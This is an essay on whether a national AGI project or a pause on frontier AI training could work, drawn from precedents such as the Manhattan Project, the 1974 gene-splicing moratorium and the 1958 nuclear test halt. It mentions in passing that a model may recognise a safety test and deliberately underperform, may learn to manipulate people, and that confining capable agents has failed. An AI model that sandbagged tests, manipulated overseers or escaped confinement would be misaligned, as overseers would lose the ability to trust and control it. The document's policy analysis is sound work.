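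Japan's Fifth Generation machines ran, but ordinary processors were improving so quickly that few companies wanted specialised ones. In June 1992 the government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. According to a New York Times report from that week, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the country's ability to stick to a long-term plan had become a liability.

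Accounts of the project differ on how rigid its plan was. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, an outside review, criticises the predetermined phases and milestones as better suited to industrial development than to ten years of basic research. The FGCS Digital Archive's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* says that officials planned each of the three stages only at the end of the previous one, and set the budget according to results. Both may be right, because the reviews between stages could change the details but never replaced logic programming as the foundation.

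Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project. They argue that it aimed to do basic research for the benefit of the whole world, so the lack of commercial products is not a failure. The project did train engineers who took their experience back to Japanese companies. But its founders had promised a new generation of computers, and they fell short of that promise.

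### How well the analogy fits AI

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that a crash programme for AGI could work only once researchers have broken the problem into well-defined parts that many teams can work on at once. Levin and Maas write that the US government could have spent 40 per cent of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. The Pentagon's research agency made the mistake of funding AI too early. Its Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993, long before anyone understood what AGI would require.

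In 2020, Levin and Maas inferred from investors' behaviour that AGI was not yet close enough for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. By that test, investors now think it is close enough. But the same investment weakens the case for a government programme. Levin and Maas expected such an effort to have ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, more than private investors could provide. Anthropic's compute bill is about $40 billion a year. Ten times that is $400 billion, or 1.3 per cent of US output, which is more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. A hundred times the bill would be 13 per cent of US output.

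In this respect AI looks more like Japanese computing in the 1980s than atomic physics in the 1940s. According to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*, the Fifth Generation project never spent even 1 per cent of the electronics industry's annual research spending. When the industry changed direction, the government had no way to reverse the change.

AI companies also use some of the successful methods without government help. They build data centres before they know which models will run there, which is less risky than building early was at Oak Ridge, because the same chips can train almost any model. Several developers are already trying to build AGI in parallel. A national project that merged them could fund a larger training run, but it would replace several attempts with one. The loss might be modest because the leading developers use broadly similar methods, though this also means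 they could all be making the same mistake.

Gathering knowledge for a government AI project would be harder than it was for the Manhattan Project in 1942. That project relied on companies too, but they were not giving up a product they already sold. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs and a fee of one dollar. Customers choose an AI developer over its rivals because of its training methods. If the government made developers share those methods, they would want compensation and might hold back their best ideas until they knew the terms.

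The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had one customer, the government, which wanted the product whatever it cost. Neither programme needed individuals and firms to adopt its technology, according to a 2010 paper in *Research Policy* quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*. AI has a mass market, as fuel does. This is mostly an advantage, because customers help pay for the work and show what is useful. But if cheap open-weight models drove prices down, a data centre's owner could default on a government-guaranteed loan even if the data centre worked perfectly, as happened with Great Plains.

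The biggest difference is that nobody agrees on what would count as finished. Showing that an AI can match people at every kind of mental work would take an enormous number of tests. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once tied the term AGI to $100 billion in profits, and in October 2025 they agreed that a panel of experts would verify any claim to have reached it. Officials running a national project could declare success early, to please a president, or never, to protect their budget. Tests of ability also don't show that a model is safe enough to use, as a trial does for a vaccine, and a model that passes all of them may be the most dangerous one yet.

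Warp Speed is the most useful of the five precedents, because private companies did the work and the government paid for particular things the companies would have bought too late or not at all. An AI version would need an equally specific product. Data centres secure enough to resist foreign spies would be a better choice than more capable models, which companies already compete to make. An outside team could also test the data centres' security by trying to break in.

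### Objections to a national AGI project

Security is also one of the better arguments for a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's parameters. Barnett and Scher accept that a single project could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous models.

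They still consider it unacceptably risky, and rate the danger of both war and losing control of the AI as high. On their account, the project would have to do seven difficult things:

- stay ahead of other countries
- keep the technology from terrorists
- avoid a war
- overcome limits on hardware and software
- keep control of the AI
- turn its lead into a decisive advantage
- prevent its own leaders from seizing power

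If a project had an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the seven tasks, it would succeed at all of them only 48 per cent of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since a project with a long lead could be more careful throughout, but the chance of success at most of these tasks seems lower than 90 per cent.

Another objection is that the announcement alone could start a race. Japan's experience supports this. The Fifth Generation project cost only about $400 million and failed to change the industry, yet American companies were frightened enough to form a research consortium, and the project helped persuade the Pentagon to start its own AI programme. A project hundreds of times larger, with military dominance as its stated purpose, would presumably alarm the Chinese government much more.

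Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving the work to companies. The leaders of a government project would need to remain willing to abandon the race if they found they could not make the technology safe.

### When the first reason disappears

The Manhattan Project shows how hard that can be. It began because scientists feared that Germany was building a bomb. In late November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos searched the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in newly liberated Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded that Germany was nowhere near completing a bomb.

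Work on the bomb continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos around the end of 1944 because the original reason for building the bomb had gone. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to save time than after the surrender.

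Part of the explanation is that the United States was still at war with Japan. The project's leaders had discussed dropping the bomb on a Japanese fleet as early as May 1943, so Germany was not their only target. A government that expected to invade Japan had an obvious reason to finish a weapon that might end the war.

The money already spent was also a reason to continue the Manhattan Project. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the office of war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and would face relentless investigation if it failed. Most members of Congress knew nothing about it. In February 1944 congressional leaders had given the War Department what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a blank cheque, so there was no public debate in which anyone could ask whether the German threat still existed. The project continued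 to assemble weapons after Japan surrendered.

The Commission's proposal similarly rests on a race with China. If American intelligence later found that China was far from AGI, the project would already have thousands of staff, long-term contracts and half-built data centres. Its supporters could cite drug discovery, economic growth or another rival as a reason to finish.

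## Publicly backed work that was halted

The Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose was gone, but scientists and governments have stopped other publicly backed work partway through. Worries about safety or war led to three of these halts. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958, biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and the US government stopped paying for certain virus research in 2014. Congress ended two other projects, a supersonic airliner in 1971 and the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, mainly because of their cost.

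| Halt | Who decided | What stopped | Already spent | What continued | Who checked | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Eleven scientists, then their colleagues | Two types of experiment | Ordinary research grants | Other gene splicing | Colleagues and funders | 7 months |
| Virus research, 2014–17 | US government | New federal money for making three kinds of virus more dangerous | Ordinary grants and contracts | Surveillance, computer models, 10 exempted projects | Funding agencies | 38 months |
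| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments, separately | Test explosions | Test sites and laboratories, which stayed open | Design and production of weapons | Distant instruments, no inspectors | 34 months |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress | All federal funding | Nearly $1 billion | Nothing | Congress, through the budget | Permanent |
| Super Collider, 1993 | Congress | Construction | Over $2 billion | Closing the site | Congress, through the budget | Permanent |

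### Gene splicing

In 1973 researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. They mostly used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared that an altered strain could spread antibiotic resistance or cancer genes. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had postponed one of his experiments in 1971 after a colleague phoned to object.

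*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The halt was to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the altered molecules from spreading. The paper also proposed an international meeting early the next year. The moratorium therefore had a narrow scope, a condition for ending and an approximate date for deciding whether that condition had been met.

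Their letter had no legal force, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for the vast majority of the work and could withdraw its support. The inventors of the technique had also signed the letter, and one of them had already been limiting access to an essential tool. For almost a year, only one plasmid, a small ring of DNA, was known to work for copying foreign genes in *E. coli*. The memo *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments* (1974), apparently by Stanley Cohen of Stanford, describes sending the plasmid only to scientists who promised to avoid certain experiments and not to pass it on. Its author could not enforce those promises but knew of nobody who had broken one.

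About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They knew little more about the hazards than they had the previous July. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer asked what had changed in six months. The best answer came from a session at the meeting, led by the biologist Sydney Brenner, on designing bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory. A group of researchers worked late that night on one such design.

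On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's statement that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the final document, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). It set out four levels of containment for experiments of increasing risk and still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes. According to Fredrickson, an NIH committee adopted the document the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

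NIH issued fuller guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the first version bound only scientists with NIH money, though other agencies soon adopted it and most companies chose to comply. Congress considered several bills, including one for a total moratorium, but passed none, so the government had no authority over private laboratories. According to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, the patent office encouraged compliance by handling applications faster if the applicant certified that it followed the guidelines. As experience showed that the danger was small, NIH relaxed the rules. In 1981 it exempted work with the standard laboratory strain, which about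 80 per cent of studies used.

The moratorium worked partly because the scientists gave up so little by observing it. They could use the same equipment and staff for other experiments, and nobody was selling a product yet, although Stanford applied for a patent on the technique while the halt was in force. An AI developer that stops training for long risks tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. Biologists could also test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but engineers have no equally reliable way to confine a capable model, as the behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed.

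Setting a date in advance is easier to copy. On the first day of a pause, a developer could announce an end date and an outside meeting to decide when work should resume. OpenAI announced neither when it put its largest training run on hold in August 2026.

### Virus experiments

In 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories revived a dispute about "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists alter a virus to see what would make it more dangerous. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would provide no new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Surveillance of natural viruses could continue, and the head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently necessary for public health or national security.

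The government's control over the pause depended on how projects were funded. In November the U.S. Government explained that researchers working under contract had already stopped, while those with existing grants were under a voluntary pause. Officials could only encourage privately funded laboratories to join. NIH first wrote to 18 projects. NIH director Francis Collins later said that the pause had affected 21 projects, 10 of which eventually received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. So many exemptions may mean that officials drew the first list too broadly or that agencies found it hard to refuse their own researchers.

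The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, which it expected to do in less than a year but took 38 months to do. The expert advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished their recommendations in June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Officials took another 18 months to turn the recommendations into a policy. On 19 December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the pause with a requirement that the health department review each risky proposal before NIH could fund it.

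A stated condition for ending a pause prevents arguments about whether the pause is over, but it does little to shorten the pause when the people who must meet the condition lose nothing by being slow. The biologists of 1974 wanted to resume their experiments and had already scheduled a meeting. In 2014 the delay hurt the virologists, but officials controlled the timetable.

Neither side was satisfied with the new review. Collins did not think it changed much. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have preferred to see it working before the pause ended, and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wanted the ban on federal money extended to private money. The dispute resumed, and in May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding again for dangerous experiments of this kind.

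Such a funding pause would barely affect frontier AI, because federal contracts are tiny compared with what developers spend on compute. Cutting off federal AI money would stop projects at national laboratories and universities, including much of the Genesis Mission, but the largest training runs would continue. The closest equivalents to NIH are the big cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI compute. They could refuse to supply chips for a training run, much as the memo's author rationed the plasmid. But several of them train frontier models themselves or own shares in companies that do, and a joint refusal would raise the antitrust problem again.

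### Nuclear tests

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped, as did Britain. Each government declared its own halt, without a treaty. They gave up little at first because they had just tested heavily. The United States alone had carried out more than 70 tests that year, which gave its scientists plenty of results to study.

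The moratorium covered only explosions, and the rest of the arms race continued. The American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. From 1960, Los Alamos also secretly ran a few dozen experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, which its managers judged to be allowed under the moratorium. A pause on large training runs would similarly allow work on new chips and better methods to continue.

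Talks on a permanent ban had opened in Geneva on the day the American suspension began, but they stalled over inspections. Other countries can detect the radioactive debris from an atmospheric test, but the instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government refused because it feared that spies would discover how far it had exaggerated its nuclear strength, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023).

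Support for the moratorium weakened on several sides. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing after giving notice. France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government later complained that a Western ally was still testing. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons. British ministers, however, were very reluctant to resume testing, and neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for it, according to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*.

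On 31 August 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb the next day and more than 50 over about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons on 30 October, the largest human-made explosion ever. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the preparations must have begun during the moratorium. The United States tested underground within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion but did not begin its own atmospheric series in the Pacific until April 1962.

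Kennedy concluded that he should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In a March 1962 speech, he argued that a free country cannot keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never take place. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had already opposed returning to an "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the U.S. Department of State's *October 1961*.

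In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, so the governments could ban the tests they were able to detect from a distance without settling their dispute over on-site inspections.

A large training run is more like an underground test than an atmospheric one, because it leaves no debris for a rival to collect. A government could use an AI pause to prepare a surprise by gathering chips, data and finished code, then starting a huge run on the day it withdrew. If rivals noticed quickly, the surprise would be smaller than in 1961, because a frontier run takes months while a nuclear test gives its results at once. A rival with chips and staff ready could start its own run before the first one finished. Kennedy's worry about bored scientists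 also applies less to AI, since researchers at a paused developer could improve safeguards or test existing models.

The test moratorium also gives some support to the case for a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies and could not inspect each other, yet they stopped nearly all their nuclear tests for almost three years, with no penalty for breaking the arrangement. A six-month AI pause would be much shorter, and would probably end before a country that joined in good faith had both a reason to cheat and time to prepare. But the moratorium involved only three governments, and France still weakened it from outside. An AI pause would have to cover several companies in at least two countries, and a trailing developer that didn't join could gain more from a few months of training than France gained from its first bombs.

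### The airliner and the collider

President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic airliner in 1963, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists in politics. The government originally planned to pay 75 per cent of the development cost, and Boeing won the design contract. Aircraft flying faster than sound create a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the Air Force flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months to test public reaction, and received 15,000 complaints, according to MiGFlug's *The Boeing 2707*.

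Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* credits these sonic booms with the opponents' victory, while HistoryNet reports that senators mostly debated whether the aircraft made economic sense. The two explanations are compatible, because an airliner that cannot fly fast over land has fewer profitable routes. In March 1971 the House voted 215–204 and the Senate 51–46 to end the funding. Supporters tried to revive the project in May, arguing that it would be foolish to cancel when the government had spent $1 billion and 26 airlines had ordered 122 aircraft. The Senate refused again, by a wider margin.

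The Super Collider was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, in a ring-shaped tunnel about 54 miles long under Texas. The first attempt in Congress to cancel it failed in the House in 1991, by 165 votes to 251, according to the American Physical Society's *October 1993*. The estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion by June 1993, and GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993) criticises the Energy Department and its contractor for being slow to tell Congress. The project also competed for money with the International Space Station. The House saved the station by a single vote that June and voted against the collider by a large majority the next day. The Senate wanted to continue, but negotiators from both chambers ended the project on 21 October, as the American Institute of Physics' *It's Over* (1993)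 reports. By then, workers had dug 14 miles of tunnel.

In both cases other countries carried on. Britain and France built 20 Concordes and the Soviet Union built 17 Tu-144s, but Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* finds that both programs needed huge subsidies. American plane makers lost almost nothing by staying out. American physics lost some prestige when Europe's Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, but American scientists worked on the experiments and everyone could read the results. A lead in AI could be far more valuable to the rival that held it, and its benefits could be less available to others. The airliner is still a useful warning, because officials had treated foreign competition as proof that the market existed.

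### Whether money already spent protects a project

The billion dollars spent on the airliner and the two billion spent on the collider did not save either project. This looks like a victory for the economists' advice to ignore sunk costs, but Congress did not need much discipline to follow it. Let *V* be the value of the finished project, *c* the cost of completing it and *k* the cost of closing it down. Continuing makes sense if

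$$V > c - k$$

Normally *c* falls as the work proceeds, so a half-finished project becomes easier to justify even to someone who ignores everything already spent. With the collider the opposite happened. In 1987 it had to be worth $5.3 billion. By late 1993 the government and Texas had spent about $2 billion, and at least $9 billion of work remained. Closing it would cost $568 million, according to GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994), so the finished machine had to be worth at least

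$$9 - 0.57 \approx \$8.4 \text{ billion}$$

If Texas had also recovered the full $539 million refund it demanded, the figure would have been about $7.9 billion. Either way, finishing the collider looked like a worse bargain than starting it had. The airliner had a similar problem. Gizmodo reports that Boeing would have needed at least another $500 million just to fly two prototypes, which airlines could not have used to carry passengers.

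Unlike the collider's tunnel, which had no other tenant, a data centre can still serve customers during a pause on training. At the $55 billion price used earlier, finishing a half-built one-gigawatt site would take another $27.5 billion, while five years of rent at the Oracle price is worth about $53 billion. The owner would want to finish it unless expected rents fell by nearly half. The main financial obstacle to an AI pause is therefore the money that owners expect to earn, and the two cancellations offer little guidance on how to overcome it.

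Congress could also stop the airliner and the collider easily, by leaving them out of the next budget. Opponents didn't have to prove that the projects were dangerous, and if they lost one year, they could try again the next. Most AI spending never comes up for such a vote.

Public money might even go to companies hurt by a pause. National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes a series of close votes in 1971 on federal help for plane makers. In August, less than five months after refusing more money for the supersonic airliner, the Senate voted 49–48 to guarantee up to $250 million in loans for Lockheed, whose L-1011 airliner had brought it close to bankruptcy. Lockheed had thousands of workers and owed large debts to its banks. If a long pause threatened a major AI developer or its lenders with bankruptcy, Congress's decision would be much more like the one about Lockheed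 than the one about the collider.

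## How public funding could allow for a stop

Congress stopped the airliner and the collider by refusing to fund them for another year. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a government that wants to support it and still be able to halt it must set the terms before giving that support. Funding alone gives the government little influence, because federal contracts are tiny compared with what a developer spends on compute. Developers would find a grid connection, a federal site or an export licence harder to replace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using chips in the same way, so that a company that refused oversight could not get enough of the best chips for a frontier training run.

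An agreement of this kind could contain four rules. A law could also impose the speed limit on developers that take no public support.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | Main cost | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding in stages | The next instalment falls due | A safety board outside the funding agency | About $1 billion a month if a one-gigawatt site waits idle | Training elsewhere with private money |
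| Pause clause | An official order or a failed safety test | The contracting agency, after an outside evaluator confirms the cause | About $1.3 billion per gigawatt for six months | Getting taxpayers to fund a pause the developer wanted anyway |
| Public compute switches to safety | Any declared pause on large training runs | The Energy Department | Scientists lose computer time | Calling other AI research "safety" |
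| Speed limit | A developer finishes a much stronger model | A regulator with evaluators inside the company | Slower research | Many small upgrades, or AI research disguised as ordinary coding |

### Funding in stages

The government would pay in instalments, releasing each one only after the developer had shown that the next step was safe. The Commerce Department already pays TSMC's grant in instalments, but ties them to construction and production. For AI, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four checkpoints: before pre-training, before later training, before the developer's own staff use the model, and whenever the model gains access to new systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the engineers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low.

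Officials should start reviewing a training plan while the site is still under construction, because a finished one-gigawatt site costs its owner about $1 billion a month even if nobody uses it.

A developer could also serve customers from the subsidised site and train its riskiest model elsewhere. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover all of the developer's frontier training, and some developers would then turn down the subsidy. The tests can also mislead, because a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

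### Who pays during a pause

A standard clause in federal contracts lets an official order a contractor to stop work for 90 days. The official must then cancel the order or end the contract, unless both sides agree to a longer stop. The contractor can claim its extra costs. A six-month pause would need a clause that allows a longer stop. It would be fair for the developer to pay for the pause if its model fails a test, and for the government to pay if it orders a pause for another reason, such as a treaty or an accident at a different company.

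The government should pay a fixed sum instead of covering actual losses. In the earlier one-gigawatt example, renting out the chips cut the owner's loss from $4.1 billion to $1.3 billion. An owner whose losses were fully covered would have no reason to look for customers, but one who received a fixed $1.3 billion would, because it would bear any loss above that amount. The payment could rise if market rents fell, since a joint pause might increase the loss to $2.4 billion.

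Congress could probably impose a pause of this length without paying anyone, but a promise of payment would give companies and lenders less reason to fight the order in court. Loan guarantees need a similar clause that postpones repayments, so that a pause does not cause a default.

### Computers that switch to safety research

Public computers are easier to redirect to safety research because no company has to agree. Solstice, the Energy Department's planned supercomputer, would be about as powerful as 210,000 H100s. If OpenAI had devoted 4 per cent of its compute to safety research, the same share as Anthropic, it would have used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s for that work at the end of 2025. During a pause, Solstice could therefore supply about twice as much compute for safety research as a leading developer, though scientists in other fields would have to wait to use it.

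The government would also have to decide what counts as safety research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would avoid most disputes over this by requiring researchers to publish their results and, with some exceptions, their code. A company that used the reserved chips to improve its own models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers could not use a company's secret training code without revealing it, so their experiments might be less relevant to real models.

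The group would apply this rule to private companies as well. It suggests reserving about 5 per cent of a developer's compute at first, and eventually 25 per cent for published safety research and 70 per cent for outside customers. That would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable, compared with perhaps two thirds today. A company might get round the limit by having a customer generate training data with its models and then buying the data, so the group would ban both such purchases and training on customers' data.

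### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. He proposes 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months.

The effect depends on how fast models are improving. If their usefulness for research doubles every *T* months, and developers must wait *w* months before using a new one, the best permitted model is

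$$2^{-w/T}$$

times as useful as the newest. The doubling times in this table are invented.

| Wait | Usefulness if it doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 95% | 90% |
| 60 days | 80% | 63% |
| 90 days | 71% | 50% |
| 9 months | 35% | 13% |

The rule has more effect when progress is fast, when people also have the least time to notice mistakes. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect the rule to have little downside. Under a nine-month wait, the public would probably get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it to build a successor.

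The AI Futures Project would apply the wait to every model, so that developers couldn't avoid it by releasing small upgrades. Evaluators would still have to examine how staff use AI and decide whether it is helping with AI research, which is hard because so much of that research is ordinary programming.

### Amodei's five principles

The speed limit is one of five rules that Amodei proposed on 30 November for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises them, the law would require:

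- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents
- tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases and internal training
- outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's
- a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to improve the next one
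- capability thresholds that stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safety and security have not kept up

Parekh observes that the power to block training, together with the thresholds, comes close to requiring a licence to train. This goes further than the power to block or deter dangerous deployments that Amodei asked for in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

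In September, Amodei also considered a cap on the compute used to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. But a threshold, like the list of traits in the Sanders bill, may apply only after a model has been trained. A regulator could use planned compute to choose which training runs to review, then test the models during training to decide which runs must stop.

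Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. His June proposals would have let states regulate only outside the safety functions covered by a federal law. He also says obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and adds that liability cannot ensure safety on its own.

Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's September plan in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* because bank supervisors have an effect only when serious government penalties back them up. The November proposals partly meet this objection by giving the government power to stop training, but they do not remove Karpf's doubt that a company's moral concerns and its financial interests can be aligned.

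### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published two principles the same day. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

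OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of *pᵢ* at each of *n* places, its perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". It is a reasonable measure of pre-training, but it may not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which improves a model's work on long tasks without necessarily improving its predictions of ordinary text. It is also a poor way to compare models with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did.

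Constantin notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education writer Stephen Downes calls OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is a little harsh, since a duty to prove safety before each step would be strict if someone enforced it.

### One national project

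A halt is easier to arrange if only one organisation has to agree. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of honouring a pause. The chance that all of them do is

$$0.9^5 = 59\%$$

Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one list of thresholds for pausing without the risk that the least careful competitor would gain by ignoring it.

In that design, any engineer who suspected imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Engineers would report dangerous abilities well before they reached the level that required a pause.

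Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts binding power to decide whether the project could resume. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board's members much like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members and no more than three from one party. Resuming would take a supermajority. If that meant four votes out of five, two unconvinced members could keep the project stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely, because engineers cannot yet write a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's.

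But a national project may be less willing to stop than a company. If its leaders had only a 50 per cent chance of honouring a pause, a pause would be more likely with the five separate developers. Officials who had promised to beat China would find it hard to admit that they should wait. The project would also give a few people control of a very powerful technology, and rivals might respond by racing or threatening an attack. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends detailed plans for threats of war and for an attempted coup by people inside the project.

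### A partnership of allies

Belfield proposes a project shared by the United States, allies such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and private companies. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a pilot computing centre in the United States and train one frontier model there. If that went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger centre. Eventually the project might absorb the remaining private and national projects.

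An allied project would have some advantages for a halt. The partners could stop by declining to fund the next stage, and allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment could withdraw their help. The American government would still probably make the main decisions. Preparing a surprise would also be harder in an allied project, which might reassure China.

Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and ranks the allied one first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peace and protection against misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements. The case for sharing costs has weakened since 2024. Belfield thought a company would have to risk its survival to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one training project, but a few American companies together now spend that much in a year.

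Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* finds that pooling countries' resources could produce a larger lead and therefore more time to pause. Pooling could also make the project slower and harder to protect from spies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* prefers an explicitly temporary arrangement among democracies, with fixed voting shares, and with benefits and sovereignty guarantees for countries outside it. *The Hopium Wars* rejects a democratic coalition trying to beat China to AGI, arguing that only machines would win such a race. A partnership that used its whole lead to go faster would deserve that criticism.

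### Checking an international halt

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Belfield proposes identity numbers and a registry for the most advanced ones, followed by random audits. The count would have to be accurate, because inspectors who missed 3 per cent of China's chips could miss a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. That run needed the equivalent of about 140,000 H100s for 100 days, and China probably has the equivalent of about five million. On H100s, a run of that size would draw about 180 megawatts, which grid records or satellite images might reveal unless the chips were spread over several sites.

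Random checks work well on chips that inspectors know about. If a share *v* of them is doing banned work, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is

$$1-(1-v)^n$$

If 5 per cent of the chips were breaking the rules, 60 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But this assumes that an inspector can tell what each chip is doing. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a banned computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre. Belfield describes sending coded challenges to random chips to see whether they answer in time, but this shows only whether a chip is busy. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to detect because much of it consists of running a model on tasks, as a customer would.

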